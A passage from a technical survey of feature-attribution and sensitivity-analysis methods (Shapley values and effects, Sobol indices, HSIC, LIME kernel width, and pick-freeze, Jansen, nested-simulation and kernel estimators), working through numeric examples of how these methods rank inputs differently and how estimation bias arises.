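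The local methods also differ from each other at (3, 2, 2). Occlusion assigns the product's full 4.8 to each of X2 and X3, so its scores add up to 12.6, although the output is 7.8. Integrated Gradients and SHAP split the 4.8 between X2 and X3, so X1 ranks first.

The attributions also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 2, 2) instead of zero, only X1 differs from it at the point (0.5, 2, 2). Integrated Gradients, SHAP and occlusion then assign the whole difference of 0.5 to X1 and nothing to the other two inputs.

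Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree here only because X2 and X3 enter the product in the same way. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work through an example where they differ, f = x1 + x1·x2². SHAP splits the interaction x1·x2² equally, whereas Integrated Gradients gives one third to x1 and two thirds to x2. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, the interaction equals 4, so SHAP ranks x1 first (3 against 2) and Integrated Gradients ranks x2 first (2.67 against 2.33). Both pairs of scores add up to the output of 5. Gradient × input gives x1 a score of 5 and x2 a score of 8, which add up to 13.

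Even when local scores are averaged over many points, the feature ranking depends on which score is used. With normally distributed inputs, X1 in the original example ranks first by average absolute SHAP value (0.80, against 0.38 for each of the other two inputs) but last by average squared gradient (1, against 1.44 for each of the others). In *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models*, Larsen and Alexanderian (2026) regard derivative-based global measures as good for finding unimportant inputs but not for ranking the important ones accurately.

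Such disagreements are common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings). In their view, asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct usually means asking which assumptions one prefers.

### Credit for features that play no part in a prediction

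In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) object to local Shapley values on different grounds. Their example is a function that outputs a1·X1 + a2·X2 if X6 is zero or less, and a3·X3 + a4·X4 if X6 is positive. For an input with a negative X6, changing X3 doesn't affect the output, but X3's Shapley value is still generally not zero, even when the features are independent and the value is calculated exactly.

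This happens because X3 joins before X6 in half of the possible orders. The regime is still undecided then, so the value of X3 shifts the average output. If the two regimes are equally likely, X3 receives a quarter of a3·(x3 − E[X3]). I hesitate to call this an error, because Shapley values account for the difference between a prediction and an average, and the average includes both regimes. But it will mislead a user who only wants to know which features the model uses for this input.

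Amoukou and Brunel propose grouping inputs for which the same features matter and computing a global importance score for each feature within each group. The score is the average squared difference between the output and the best prediction without that feature. When the average is taken over all inputs instead of one group, it equals the numerator of the total Sobol index, so the method is in effect a regional version of that index. With all the coefficients equal to 1 and inputs uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the scores in the first regime are 1/3 for X1, X2 and X6, and zero for the rest.

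### Shapley effects

Shapley effects apply the same rule to variance. The inputs still join one by one, but they now add to the share of variance explained by the inputs that have joined, Var(E[Y|X_S])/Var(Y), where X_S is the set of those inputs. Adding another input never reduces this share, so Shapley effects are never negative. Local Shapley values can be negative, and Amoukou and Brunel point out that positive and negative contributions may cancel, leaving an influential feature with a score near zero.

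When the inputs are independent, each one receives its own first-order index plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. With three inputs:

Sh_1 = S_1 + S_12/2 + S_13/2 + S_123/3

The total index includes the same terms but doesn't divide them among the inputs, so S_i ≤ Sh_i ≤ S_Ti. In the running example, X1 has no interactions, so its Shapley effect equals its first-order index, 0.41. The interaction between X2 and X3 accounts for 0.59 of the variance and is split equally, giving each a Shapley effect of 0.295.

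| Index | X1 | X2 | X3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Shapley effect | 0.41 | 0.295 | 0.295 | 1 |
| Total | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.59 |

X1 has the largest Shapley effect but the smallest total index. Iooss and Prieur consider the total indices partly redundant because they count interactions more than once, and suggest using Shapley effects to decide which inputs to fix at a constant. This works if the inputs are independent and the Shapley effect is exactly zero, because the total index is then zero too. But an input with a small Shapley effect can still have a large total index. If ten inputs affect the output only through an interaction among all ten, each has a Shapley effect of 0.1 and a total index of 1, so fixing any one of them could remove all the variation in the output.

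Shapley effects must also be estimated from samples, and the estimates can differ for inputs whose true effects are equal. In *ShapleyX* (2025), Bennett fitted polynomials to 256 runs of a six-input product function whose true effects come in three equal pairs. The estimates were 0.360 and 0.345 for the top pair (true value 0.347), and 0.025 and 0.033 for the bottom pair (true value 0.033). The 95% confidence intervals missed the true value for three of the six inputs.

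### What correlated inputs do to the indices

Let Y = X1 + X2, where both inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose they are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The variance of Y is 2 + 2ρ, of which 2ρ comes from the covariance and belongs to neither input alone. Knowing X1 now also reveals something about X2, so E[Y|X1] = (1 + ρ)·X1. The indices are:

S_1 = (1 + ρ)/2 and S_T1 = (1 − ρ)/2

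At ρ = 0.5, each input has a first-order index of 0.75 and a total index of 0.25. The first-order indices add up to 1.5 and each exceeds its total index, neither of which is possible with independent inputs. X1's total index is low because fixing X2 also removes part of the variation in X1. At ρ = −0.5, each first-order index is 0.25 and each total index is 0.75, a difference that looks like an interaction although the function has none.

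An input that the model ignores can also get credit if it is correlated with one that the model uses. If Y = X1 and X2 has a correlation of 0.5 with X1, the first-order index of X2 is 0.25 and its total index is 0. The Shapley effects are 0.875 for X1 and 0.125 for X2. They still add up to 1, but an effect of 0.125 could come from an interaction or just from correlation with a feature that matters. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists this ambiguity as a limitation of Shapley effects.

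A first-order index above the total index is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't identify the cause. For example, the Token Efficiency Index scores organisations from 0 to 100 on how efficiently they spend money on AI tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. One of its three inputs, the cache amortization ratio, measures how often an organisation reuses text it has paid to store. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, report a first-order index of 0.69 and a total index of 0.48 for this input. They attribute this to the input's correlation of −0.30 with another input, the cache hit rate.

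That explanation is doubtful. Wong and colleagues also write that their estimator samples each input separately from its own distribution. If so, the inputs were independent in the calculation, whatever their correlation in the data, and the true first-order index cannot exceed the true total index. The sign is wrong as well. In the sum above, a correlation of −0.30 gives a first-order index of 0.35 and a total index of 0.65, which is the opposite order. (The actual score is more complicated than a sum, so this second argument is weaker.)

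Estimation error is a more likely cause, and another pair of their numbers supports it. The cache hit rate has a total index of 0.41, and the other input alone explains 0.69 of the variance. With independent inputs, these shares cannot overlap, so their sum should be at most 1. They add up to 1.10, so at least one of the two estimates must be wrong.

For correlated inputs, *A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (Larsen and Alexanderian, 2026) proposes replacing variance with HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence. The resulting first-order and total indices always lie between 0 and 1. However, the first-order index still includes influence that an input has only through its correlation with others, so an input that the model ignores can still get a nonzero score.

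### Three meanings of "kernel"

A kernel is a function that compares two points. The kernels here mostly give higher values to closer points, and a kernel's width sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The term appears in three parts of this subject, with different consequences in each.

A kernel estimator of a Sobol index uses the kernel to select which neighbouring data points to average. The index doesn't depend on the kernel's width, so a poor width biases the estimate without changing the quantity being estimated. In LIME and HSIC attribution, the kernel's width is part of the score's definition, so changing it changes the exact score, even with unlimited data.

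### LIME's proximity weights

LIME uses a kernel to give more weight to perturbed inputs that resemble the original. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) shows that, with on/off masks and no penalty on the coefficients, LIME becomes occlusion as the kernel width shrinks to zero. When the width is very large, all masks count equally and the coefficients become Banzhaf values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all subsets of the other features.

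For Y = X1 + 1.2·X2·X3 at the point (3, 2, 2), the Banzhaf values of X1, X2 and X3 are 3, 2.4 and 2.4, and their occlusion scores are 3, 4.8 and 4.8. Changing only the width can therefore move X1 from first place to last, even with no sampling involved.

Experiments on real data show the same sensitivity. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) explained the predictions of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on a wine dataset. For one wine, raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features. Lowering it to 0.1 gave every feature a score of zero, because almost all the weight fell on the original input, leaving nothing to compare it with. Amoukou and Brunel ran LIME on a credit dataset with 20 features and found that halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients.

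There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. On a toy dataset, *OptiLIME* (2020) found that wider kernels made explanations more stable from run to run but less faithful to the model. Gaudel and colleagues found no such steady trade-off on the wine data, where very narrow kernels produced the useless explanations just described. In a simulation with a known structure, *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) found that narrower kernels recovered the structure more clearly, but a user with real data has no known structure to check against.

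A stable explanation can also be misleading. According to the theoretical analysis in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), LIME's explanation becomes stable with enough samples when its parameters are fixed, but some parameter choices can still give an important feature a coefficient of zero.

### HSIC attribution

The Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) measures whether runs with similar inputs also tend to have similar outputs. It uses one kernel to compare the inputs of two runs and another to compare their outputs. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the input and the output are independent.

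Novello and colleagues apply it to images with a 7 by 7 grid of on/off masks. Each cell's score is proportional to the squared distance between the distribution of the network's outputs with the cell kept and the distribution with it removed. The method uses the same set of masks to score every cell, so 764 or 1,536 forward passes are enough. It beat Sobol on the deletion test for all four networks. It can also score pairs of cells. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the highest score for a single cell was 8.2.

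The mask kernel has no width, because two mask values are either equal or not. Novello and colleagues set the width of the output kernel to the median of the output. If the output kernel is very wide, HSIC depends only on the difference between the two average outputs, and it ranks features in the same order as the first-order Sobol index. With a narrower kernel, HSIC also reflects changes in the spread or shape of the output distribution. In the running example with normally distributed inputs, X2 has a first-order Sobol index of zero, but its HSIC is positive because its value changes the variance of Y.

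The best evidence that kernel width can change an HSIC ranking comes from Larsen and Alexanderian's kernel-tuning study. Their test function was Y = X1 + X2/2 + X3/3 + … with independent, normally distributed inputs, so the correct order is X1, X2, X3 and so on. They used 5,000 samples and set each input's kernel width to the median distance between samples, which is a common rule. With 5 and 15 inputs, the HSIC indices ranked the inputs in the same order as the Sobol indices. With 50 inputs, the first-order HSIC indices were all close to zero and the total indices were all large and about equal.

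To score all the inputs jointly, the calculation multiplies one kernel value per input. It also compares each run with itself, and the value of this self-comparison grows with the number of inputs. Under the median rule, it averages about 1.44 per input, or about 6 for 5 inputs, 240 for 15 and more than 80 million for 50. Comparisons with the other 4,999 runs average 1 each. With 50 inputs, the self-comparisons dominate the estimate, and leaving out any one input divides them by about 1.44. Every total index is therefore near 1 − 1/1.44 = 0.31, whether the input matters or not. Larsen and Alexanderian attribute the failure to rounding error, but by this calculation it would happen even with exact arithmetic.

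Their remedy is to set the squared width to the number of inputs times the average squared size of the input. With 50 inputs, the self-comparison then averages only 2.6, and the ranking is correct again. The remedy also worked in a heat-conduction model with 35 inputs and a fluid-flow model with 126, where the median rule had failed. But a kernel that wide responds mainly to linear relations, so it could underrate an input with a U-shaped effect. The test function and the heat model are both linear, so they could not reveal this problem.

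The choice of kernel doesn't always matter. In a study of air pollution maps, *Sensitivity analysis for sets* (2023) compared five input kernels on a model with five inputs. With every kernel, two inputs scored about 40% each and the other three about 10% each. The choice could affect the results in other cases, according to the study. This was an easy test because there were few inputs and a large gap between the two groups.

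Novello and colleagues score single cells using one mask kernel at a time, so the kernels' self-comparison values aren't multiplied together. A total HSIC index for their grid would multiply 49 kernels, each of which equals 1.5 when it compares a value with itself, and 1.5 to the power of 49 is about 400 million. That may be why they found no significant advantage in using total HSIC indices.

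## How large is the error when the model can be queried freely?

An analyst who can run a model on any chosen input can use a pick-freeze estimator, which reruns the model with some inputs held fixed and the others redrawn. This method needs no kernel, so there is no bandwidth to choose. For the total index, ranking errors then come from random scatter rather than bias, but the scatter can be large enough to put the wrong feature first.

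### The sampling design

The rows of matrix A are N random settings of all d inputs, and the rows of matrix B are another N settings drawn independently. For each input i, the matrix C^(i) is a copy of A with column i taken from B. Row j of C^(i) therefore shares every input except i with row j of A, and only input i with row j of B.

Evaluating A, B and all the C matrices takes N(d + 2) model runs. Fel and colleagues apply this design to masks with 121 cells and N = 32, which takes 32 × 123 = 3,936 forward passes per image. The heatmap needs only the total index, which uses A and the C matrices, so 3,904 passes would be enough. Xplique, a software library from DEEL-AI, includes the method, and its example uses an 8 by 8 grid with N = 32, or 2,112 passes.

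The number of model runs needed grows with the number of inputs. Gamboa, Gremaud and colleagues (2020), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of 99 inputs and a limit of 1,000 runs, which leaves only ten samples for each first-order index. The analyst must also be able to set the inputs. Where that is impossible, a given-data estimator can work from existing runs (*Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators*, 2025).

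### Why Jansen's total index has no ranking bias

In this notation, the Jansen formula behind the heatmaps is

estimate of S_Ti = [ (1/2N) Σ (f(A_j) − f(C_j^(i)))² ] / V̂

where the sum runs over the N rows and V̂ is the sample variance of the scores from A.

The two settings in a row differ only in X_i, so half the squared difference of their outputs has expected value Var(Y | all inputs except X_i). Averaging this variance over the other inputs gives the numerator of S_Ti. The estimated numerator is therefore unbiased for any N, even N = 1, provided the rows are random and independent. It is also never negative, and it is exactly zero for an input that has no effect.

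The denominator V̂ is the same for every feature, so an error in it doesn't change the ranking. If V̂ is 20% too low, for example, every index comes out 25% too high. Only the scatter in the numerators can change the order.

In the running example, Y = X1 + 1.2·X2·X3, the total indices of X1 and X2 are 0.41 and 0.59, a gap of 0.18. With normally distributed inputs and N = 32, the estimated gap has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and its average) of 0.31, so X1 ranks above X2 in roughly a third of repeated experiments. The gap reaches twice its standard error only at about N = 400, which requires 2,000 runs of this three-input model.

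An unbiased estimate can be wrong most of the time. Suppose a mask cell affects the score in only one pair of masks in a hundred, but by a very large amount. With 32 pairs, there is a 72% chance that none of them shows the effect, and the cell's estimated index is then zero. The average over many repetitions is still correct, because the few samples that include the effect give estimates well above the true value.

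*An inference method for global sensitivity analysis* (Mazo and Tournier, 2023) derives confidence intervals from the fact that Jansen's numerator is a plain average. The result accounts for correlations between the features' estimates, which matter because every feature reuses the scores from A. To compare two features, an analyst can subtract their half squared differences row by row. The standard deviation of the N results, divided by √N, is the standard error of the gap between the numerators. However, the theory assumes a large N. In the rare-effect example, a sample that misses the effect would give the cell an index of zero with a standard error of zero.

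### Why small first-order indices are hard to estimate

The pick-freeze method for first-order indices relies on a covariance. Let Y and Y′ be the outputs for two settings that share only input i, such as row j of B and row j of C^(i). Once X_i is fixed at x, the two outputs are independent and each averages m_i(x), so their product averages m_i(x)². Averaging over x and subtracting the squared mean of Y gives the variance of the main effect:

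Var(E[Y|X_i]) = Cov(Y, Y′) = E[Y·Y′] − E[Y]²

When the index is small, the two terms on the right are nearly equal, so the estimate is a small difference between two large noisy numbers. *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (Owen, 2012) describes an experiment by Sobol' and Myshetskaya on a function whose output averages 27. The input of interest had a true first-order index of 0.048. With 256,000 samples, the original covariance formula gave 2.239 times the correct value.

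The simplest form of that formula estimates E[Y] from only one of the two sets of outputs. The large mean then doesn't cancel, which leaves an error of 27 times the difference between two sample means. That error has a standard deviation of about 0.09, larger than the quantity being estimated, 0.0675. Estimating E[Y] from both sets together removes the problem, because adding a constant to every output then doesn't change the formula's result.

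But the remaining noise doesn't shrink with the index. For an input with no effect, Y and Y′ are independent, and the estimated index scatters around zero with a standard error of about 1/√N. With N = 32, the standard error is about 0.18, and about half the estimates are negative.

The true first-order indices of an image with 121 cells add up to at most 1, so they average at most 0.008. Fel and colleagues estimate them with Jansen's formula, which subtracts half the average squared difference between B and C^(i) from V̂. If the scores are treated as normally distributed, a cell with a total index of 0.01 has a standard error at N = 32 of roughly 0.0025 for the total index and 0.25 for the first-order index. Most of the first-order error is shared by all the weak cells, so it doesn't affect their order, but about 0.035 is specific to the cell. Since the cell's true first-order index is at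 most 0.01, the order of the weak cells is mostly noise. This supports the suspicion that estimation error explains part of the first-order index's poor deletion scores.

Owen's remedy, called "Correlation 2", multiplies two differences:

[f(x) − f(x with x_i replaced by z_i)] × [f(y with y_i replaced by x_i) − f(y)]

Here x, y and z are independent settings of the inputs. Each bracket measures the effect of changing input i alone, with the other inputs held at different values in each bracket. If input i has little effect, both brackets are small and so is the noise in their product. The average of the product is the variance of the main effect, so the estimator is unbiased, though individual estimates can be negative.

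Each sample needs four runs, two of which can be shared among all the inputs, so 121 cells with N = 32 would take 7,808 runs. Owen compared this estimator with an older three-run formula on a product of six factors, adjusting for the extra runs. The four-run estimator was about 5.5 times as efficient for inputs with an index of 0.010 and 1.7 times as efficient at 0.041, but only 0.74 times as efficient at 0.165.

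### How the choice of formula affects the ranking

Several other formulas estimate the same total index as Jansen's but produce much worse rankings. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) tested eight such formulas on thousands of randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs, varying the input distributions, the number of runs (10 to 1,000) and the sampling method.

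The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about 0.9 with Jansen's formula and about 0.35 with three covariance-type formulas. In some simulations, the correlation for these three formulas was negative, meaning that they tended to reverse the true order. Estimates below 0 or above 1 caused these reversals. For two of the three formulas, between a quarter and three quarters of the estimates in such simulations were negative.

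A formula modelled on Owen's had the largest error, about 0.2. It estimates the share of variance explained by all inputs other than i together, then subtracts that share from 1 to get the total index of input i. When input i is unimportant, the share is close to 1, and Owen had found that the estimator performs poorly for large indices.

Xplique users can replace the Jansen estimator with one named after Glen, presumably the Glen and Isaacs formula, which is one of the three that scored about 0.35. They have little reason to switch when ranking features.

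Jansen's formula reached a correlation of about 0.9 with 2 to 20 runs per input, and its rankings were almost perfect with 40 to 60 runs. The default for heatmaps, 3,936 passes for 121 cells, is about 33 runs per cell. But Puy and colleagues designed their functions so that roughly 20% of the inputs cause 80% of the effects, which makes the inputs easier to rank than cells with similar indices.

### A bias that shrinks gaps but keeps the order

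Nested simulation, the most direct estimator of a first-order index, follows the definition. It runs the model N times at each of K chosen values of X_i, redrawing the other inputs for each run, and computes the variance of the K averages.

Each average contains some leftover noise. Its variance is that of the main effect, V, plus the average variance of Y at a fixed X_i divided by N. The average variance at a fixed X_i is Var(Y) − V, so the numerator is too high by (Var(Y) − V)/N, as Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, prove. Dividing by Var(Y) gives, to a good approximation:

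expected estimate = S_i + (1 − S_i)/N = 1/N + (1 − 1/N)·S_i

This is a noise bias like the one in the example with ten slices. With N = 10, the estimate for X1 in the running example is 0.47 instead of 0.41, and the estimates for X2 and X3 are 0.1 instead of 0. With N = 2, the three estimates are 0.70, 0.5 and 0.5. The bias moves every estimate towards 1, raises the smallest indices the most, and multiplies every gap between indices by 1 − 1/N. A larger true index still gives a larger expected estimate, so the bias alone can't reverse a ranking.

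That guarantee requires the same N for every input. An input with an index of 0.05 and 5 runs per value has an expected estimate of 0.24, while one with an index of 0.15 and 50 runs per value has an expected estimate of 0.167. This could happen in practice if an analyst optimises each input separately, because the most efficient split between K and N depends on the input's index and the shape of its main effect.

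The bias also makes the method converge slowly. With a budget of T = K·N runs, a larger N reduces the bias but leaves fewer values of X_i. At the best compromise, the mean squared error is proportional to T^(−2/3), so cutting the typical error to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many runs. Pick-freeze estimators have a mean squared error proportional to 1/T, so the same improvement takes 100 times as many.

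Zhang and Chen developed two corrections based on the jackknife, a technique that recomputes an estimate with part of the data left out. The simplest version splits the N runs at each value into two halves, then subtracts the average of the two half-sample estimates from twice the full estimate. For X2 with N = 10, the full estimate averages 0.1 and the half-sample estimates average 0.2, so the corrected estimate averages 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 = 0, which is the true value.

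This version is unbiased, but it keeps the slow T^(−2/3) rate. The full-sample and half-sample calculations use overlapping data to estimate the overall mean of Y, and the resulting correlations add variance. The split jackknife estimates the mean from a separate sample of J runs. It reaches the 1/T rate but adds a small bias of 1/J to the index. This bias is the same for every input if they all use the same J, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

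| Estimator of the first-order index | Bias in the index | Mean squared error | Where it works best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-freeze covariance | Small, shrinks with N | 1/T | Indices above 0.4 |
| Owen's Correlation 2 | None in the numerator | 1/T | Indices below 0.1 |
| Nested simulation | (1 − S_i)/N | T^(−2/3) | Generally the least accurate |
| Jackknife | None in the numerator | T^(−2/3) | Small budgets |
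| Split jackknife | 1/J | 1/T | Indices of unknown size |

The recommendations come from tests on two standard functions and a five-input model of rainfall and river flow. They assume ordinary random sampling.

Latin hypercube sampling divides the range of each input into equally likely strips and places one point in each. The points are therefore not independent, which interferes with the cancellation the jackknife relies on. In Zhang and Chen's tests with this sampling, the split jackknife with a fixed N stopped improving as the budget grew, while plain nested simulation became more accurate and was often the best method.

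But with Latin hypercube sampling, the expected estimates are no longer guaranteed to rank the inputs correctly, even if the error of every index falls. According to Zhang and Chen's formula, the main part of the bias for input i becomes the share of variance due to all interactions except pairs that include i, divided by N. Suppose input a has a first-order index of 0.20 and no interactions, b has 0.25, c has 0.15, and the interaction between b and c accounts for the other 0.40. With N = 5, the bias adds 0.40/5 = 0.08 to a and nothing to b. The expected estimates are then about 0.28 for a and 0.25 for b, which reverses their true order.

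### What changes with quasi-random masks

Fel and colleagues take their masks from a Sobol' sequence, a fixed list of points that fills the space of possible masks more evenly than random points do. Repeating the calculation with the same sequence gives the same answer, so there is no random scatter to measure. The proof that Jansen's numerator is unbiased also doesn't apply, because the masks aren't random. The error is usually smaller than with random masks, but it is fixed and its size is unknown.

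Scrambling solves this by randomising the points while preserving their even spacing. Each point is then individually uniformly distributed, which makes the numerator unbiased again. Repeating the estimation with independent scrambles shows how much the estimates vary. Owen (2026) suggests ten scrambles as a reasonable default in *Randomized quasi-Monte Carlo integration*. Ten scrambles would take 39,360 passes for a heatmap at the usual settings.

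Owen estimated the average output of five engineering formulas with 6 to 10 inputs, using 1,024 points per scramble. Scrambled points reduced the variance by a factor of 3.4 for the worst formula and about 2 million for the best, compared with the same number of random points. The method works better when the output depends mostly on main effects and low-order interactions, and Owen notes that the best results seem to need more points when there are many inputs. A heatmap has only 32 points in 242 dimensions (121 each for A and B), so its gains are probably much smaller. In the benchmark by Puy and colleagues, quasi-random points made the indices more accurate for seven of the eight formulas, but their effect on the rankings depended mostly on the other settings.

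The first point of a Sobol' sequence is zero in every coordinate, and the second is usually one half in every coordinate. If a program takes A and B from different columns of one unscrambled sequence, the first two rows of A match those of B. Replacing a cell's value in those rows changes nothing, so 2 of the 32 comparisons give no information about any cell.

*On dropping the first Sobol' point* (Owen, 2020) shows that the common practice of skipping the first point destroys the points' even spacing. With scrambled points, skipping it can increase the error by a factor proportional to √n, where n is the number of points. Sample sizes should also be powers of 2, because the points are balanced only at those sizes.

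### How fast Sobol heatmaps settle

Fel and colleagues measured how quickly the ranking of cells stops changing. They explained EfficientNet's predictions on 500 ImageNet photographs, with a coarser 7-by-7 grid, and used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each heatmap with one made from 10,000 passes.

| Forward passes | Sobol, total | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

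The experiment compared each method with its own heatmap after 10,000 passes, so it measures stability rather than accuracy. A biased method could do well by converging quickly to the wrong ranking. The two runs may also share masks. If both start at the beginning of the same Sobol' sequence, all 137 pairs of masks in the 7,000-pass run are also among the 196 pairs in the reference.

The coarser grid makes the method look faster than it is at its default settings. Each pair of masks requires 51 passes with 49 cells, compared with 123 with the default grid of 121 cells. The default of 32 pairs takes only 1,632 passes in this experiment, which is much closer to the 0.80 end of the table.

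The rank correlation can also be high even when the top of the ranking is wrong. With 49 cells, the most important one could fall to 24th place while all the others kept their order, and the correlation would still be 0.97.

Fel and colleagues also ran the deletion test on ResNet50V2 with eight different budgets:

| Mask pairs (N) | Forward passes | Deletion score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
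| 4 | 492 | 0.151 |
| 8 | 984 | 0.140 |
| 12 | 1,476 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 1,968 | 0.123 |
| 20 | 2,460 | 0.121 |
| 24 | 2,952 | 0.120 |
| 28 | 3,444 | 0.120 |
| 32 | 3,936 | 0.121 |

The deletion score hardly changes above about 2,000 passes. The order of the leading cells may still be changing, because a swap between neighbours in the ranking barely affects the score. But half the default number of passes appears to be enough for a heatmap that only has to show the important region. RISE scored 0.127 on the same network with 8,000 passes, and the Sobol method scored better with 1,968.

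## Where does the bandwidth bias of kernel estimates come from?

Pick-freeze and nested simulation both need new model runs at inputs the analyst chooses, and these runs are often impossible. A company may have kept only a log of inputs and outputs from a model it has since replaced, and a hospital's dataset contains only the ages and glucose levels its patients had. Pick-freeze needs pairs of runs that agree exactly on some inputs, so it cannot reuse earlier runs, as da Veiga, Gamboa and colleagues (2023) point out in *New estimation of Sobol' indices using kernels*. In these cases the analyst has to use given-data estimators, which work from the existing sample.

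Stored data also preserve the correlations between inputs. *Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (Da Veiga, Wahl and Gamboa, 2008) gives the example Y = X1 + X2 + X3, where the inputs are normally distributed with standard deviations of 1, 1 and 1.2, and X2 and X3 have a correlation of −0.8. The first-order indices are 0.658, 0.001 and 0.105, so learning X1 would reduce the variance of Y the most. Redrawing the inputs independently changes the indices to 0.29, 0.29 and 0.42, which puts X3 first. A kernel estimator applied to the stored data estimates the first set of indices.

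### From weighted averages to an index

The usual kernel estimator is named after Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson, who proposed its weighted average independently in 1964. Solís uses it to estimate the first-order index of input i from n stored runs:

1. Choose a kernel K and a bandwidth h. The Epanechnikov kernel, K(u) = ¾(1 − u²) for u between −1 and 1 and zero elsewhere, is a common choice.
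2. Pick a value x of the input and give run k the weight K((x − X_ik)/h), where X_ik is the value of input i in that run. Runs close to x get the most weight, and runs further away than h get none.
3. Divide the weighted sum of the outputs by the sum of the weights. The result, m̂_i(x), estimates the main effect at x.
4. Repeat this at all n observed values of the input, which gives a fitted curve.
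5. Average the squared heights of the curve, subtract the squared average output, and divide by the sample variance of Y:

estimate of S_i = [ (1/n) Σ m̂_i(X_ik)² − Ȳ² ] / s_Y²

The same n runs serve every input, so the number of model runs doesn't grow with the number of features.

Da Veiga and colleagues subtract the average of the fitted curve in step 5 instead of the average output. The two averages differ slightly, so adding a constant to every output changes the index with Solís's formula. Subtracting the average output from the data beforehand avoids this.

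If the model is slow but its inputs are quick to draw, the analyst can fit the curve to a small number of runs and evaluate it at many new input values. Da Veiga and colleagues found about 100 runs and 2,000 new values sufficient in their simulations. The extra values make the average in step 5 more precise, but they don't correct errors in the fitted curve.

Changing the bandwidth h can move the estimate almost anywhere between 0 and 1. When h is tiny, each run's only neighbour is itself, so the curve passes through every data point and the index is close to 1. As h grows, the weights even out until every run counts equally, at which point the curve is flat and the index is 0.

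### Two errors with opposite signs

Suppose that X_i is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and ignore the ends of that range for now.

Smoothing causes bias because averaging flattens the main effect. If we pick a window centre uniformly at random, then a point inside the window with probabilities given by the kernel, that point is also uniformly distributed, so the main effect there has variance Var(m_i). This variance is the sum of the variance of the window averages and the average variance within a window. The smoothed curve consists of window averages, so its variance omits the second term.

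Inside a narrow window, the main effect is nearly a straight line with slope m_i′(x). Its variance there is the squared slope times h²·μ₂, the variance of the positions in the window. Here μ₂ = ∫u²K(u)du is the variance of the kernel, treated as a probability distribution, and equals 0.2 for the Epanechnikov kernel. Averaging over all windows gives a loss of h²·μ₂·E[m_i′²].

Noise bias arises here, as in nested simulation, because each value of the fitted curve is an average of only a few outputs, so some of their scatter remains. The scatter has an average variance of (1 − S_i)·Var(Y), and averaging k equally weighted outputs divides that variance by k. For a kernel, the effective number of outputs is nh/R(K), where R(K) = ∫K(u)²du measures how concentrated the weights are. A flat kernel has R(K) = 0.5, which gives 2nh, the number of points in a window of width 2h. The Epanechnikov kernel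 has R(K) = 0.6.

Dividing both errors by Var(Y) gives

expected estimate ≈ S_i − h²·μ₂·E[m_i′²]/Var(Y) + (1 − S_i)·R(K)/(nh)

The noise term matches the earlier example of 100 runs in ten slices. A flat kernel with h = 0.05 also averages ten outputs at a time, and for an input whose true index is 0, the formula gives 0.5/(100 × 0.05) = 0.1.

The smoothing term depends on the shape of the main effect as well as its size. Two inputs can have the same index, but if one main effect completes two waves over the range and the other completes one, the first has slopes twice as steep and four times the smoothing bias.

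Da Veiga and colleagues proved a similar result for a variant that fits a straight line in each window instead of a constant. In the present notation, the expected variance of their fitted curve is approximately

Var(m_i) + h²·μ₂·Cov(m_i, m_i″) + (1 − S_i)·Var(Y)·R(K)/(nh)

The noise term is the same in both results. Integrating the covariance by parts gives −E[m_i′²] plus a term that depends only on the height and slope of the main effect at 0 and 1. The two results therefore agree exactly if the main effect is flat at both ends.

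Both formulas apply to small bandwidths. *An Upper Bound of the Bias of Nadaraya-Watson Kernel Regression* (2020) shows that Rosenblatt's classic 1969 analysis, on which they are based, becomes less accurate as the bandwidth grows.

### Why cross-validation chooses too wide a bandwidth

Cross-validation is the standard way to choose h. It leaves out one run at a time, predicts that run's output from the others, and picks the bandwidth with the smallest average squared prediction error. (Without leaving the run out, h = 0 would always win, because each output would predict itself.) Apart from the scatter, which no curve can predict, this amounts to minimising the average squared error of the fitted curve:

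h⁴·μ₂²·E[m_i″²]/4 + (1 − S_i)·Var(Y)·R(K)/(nh)

The squared error that cross-validation estimates has the same noise term as the error in the index, but its smoothing term is proportional to h⁴ instead of h². Suppose the main effect has a peak of height 1 and smoothing lowers it to 0.95. The squared error is only 0.0025, which barely affects the cross-validation score. The index uses the squared height, which falls from 1 to 0.9025, a loss almost 40 times as large. These losses add up along the curve, because smoothing lowers the peaks and raises the troughs, and both changes reduce the variance.

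Balancing h⁴ against 1/(nh) gives a bandwidth proportional to n^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much data. *Uniform in bandwidth exact rates for a class of kernel estimators* (2012) cites a 1988 proof by Härdle and colleagues that cross-validated bandwidths shrink at this rate. The smoothing bias of the index is then of order n^(−2/5). The random sampling error of a good estimator shrinks faster, at order n^(−1/2), so the bias eventually exceeds it.

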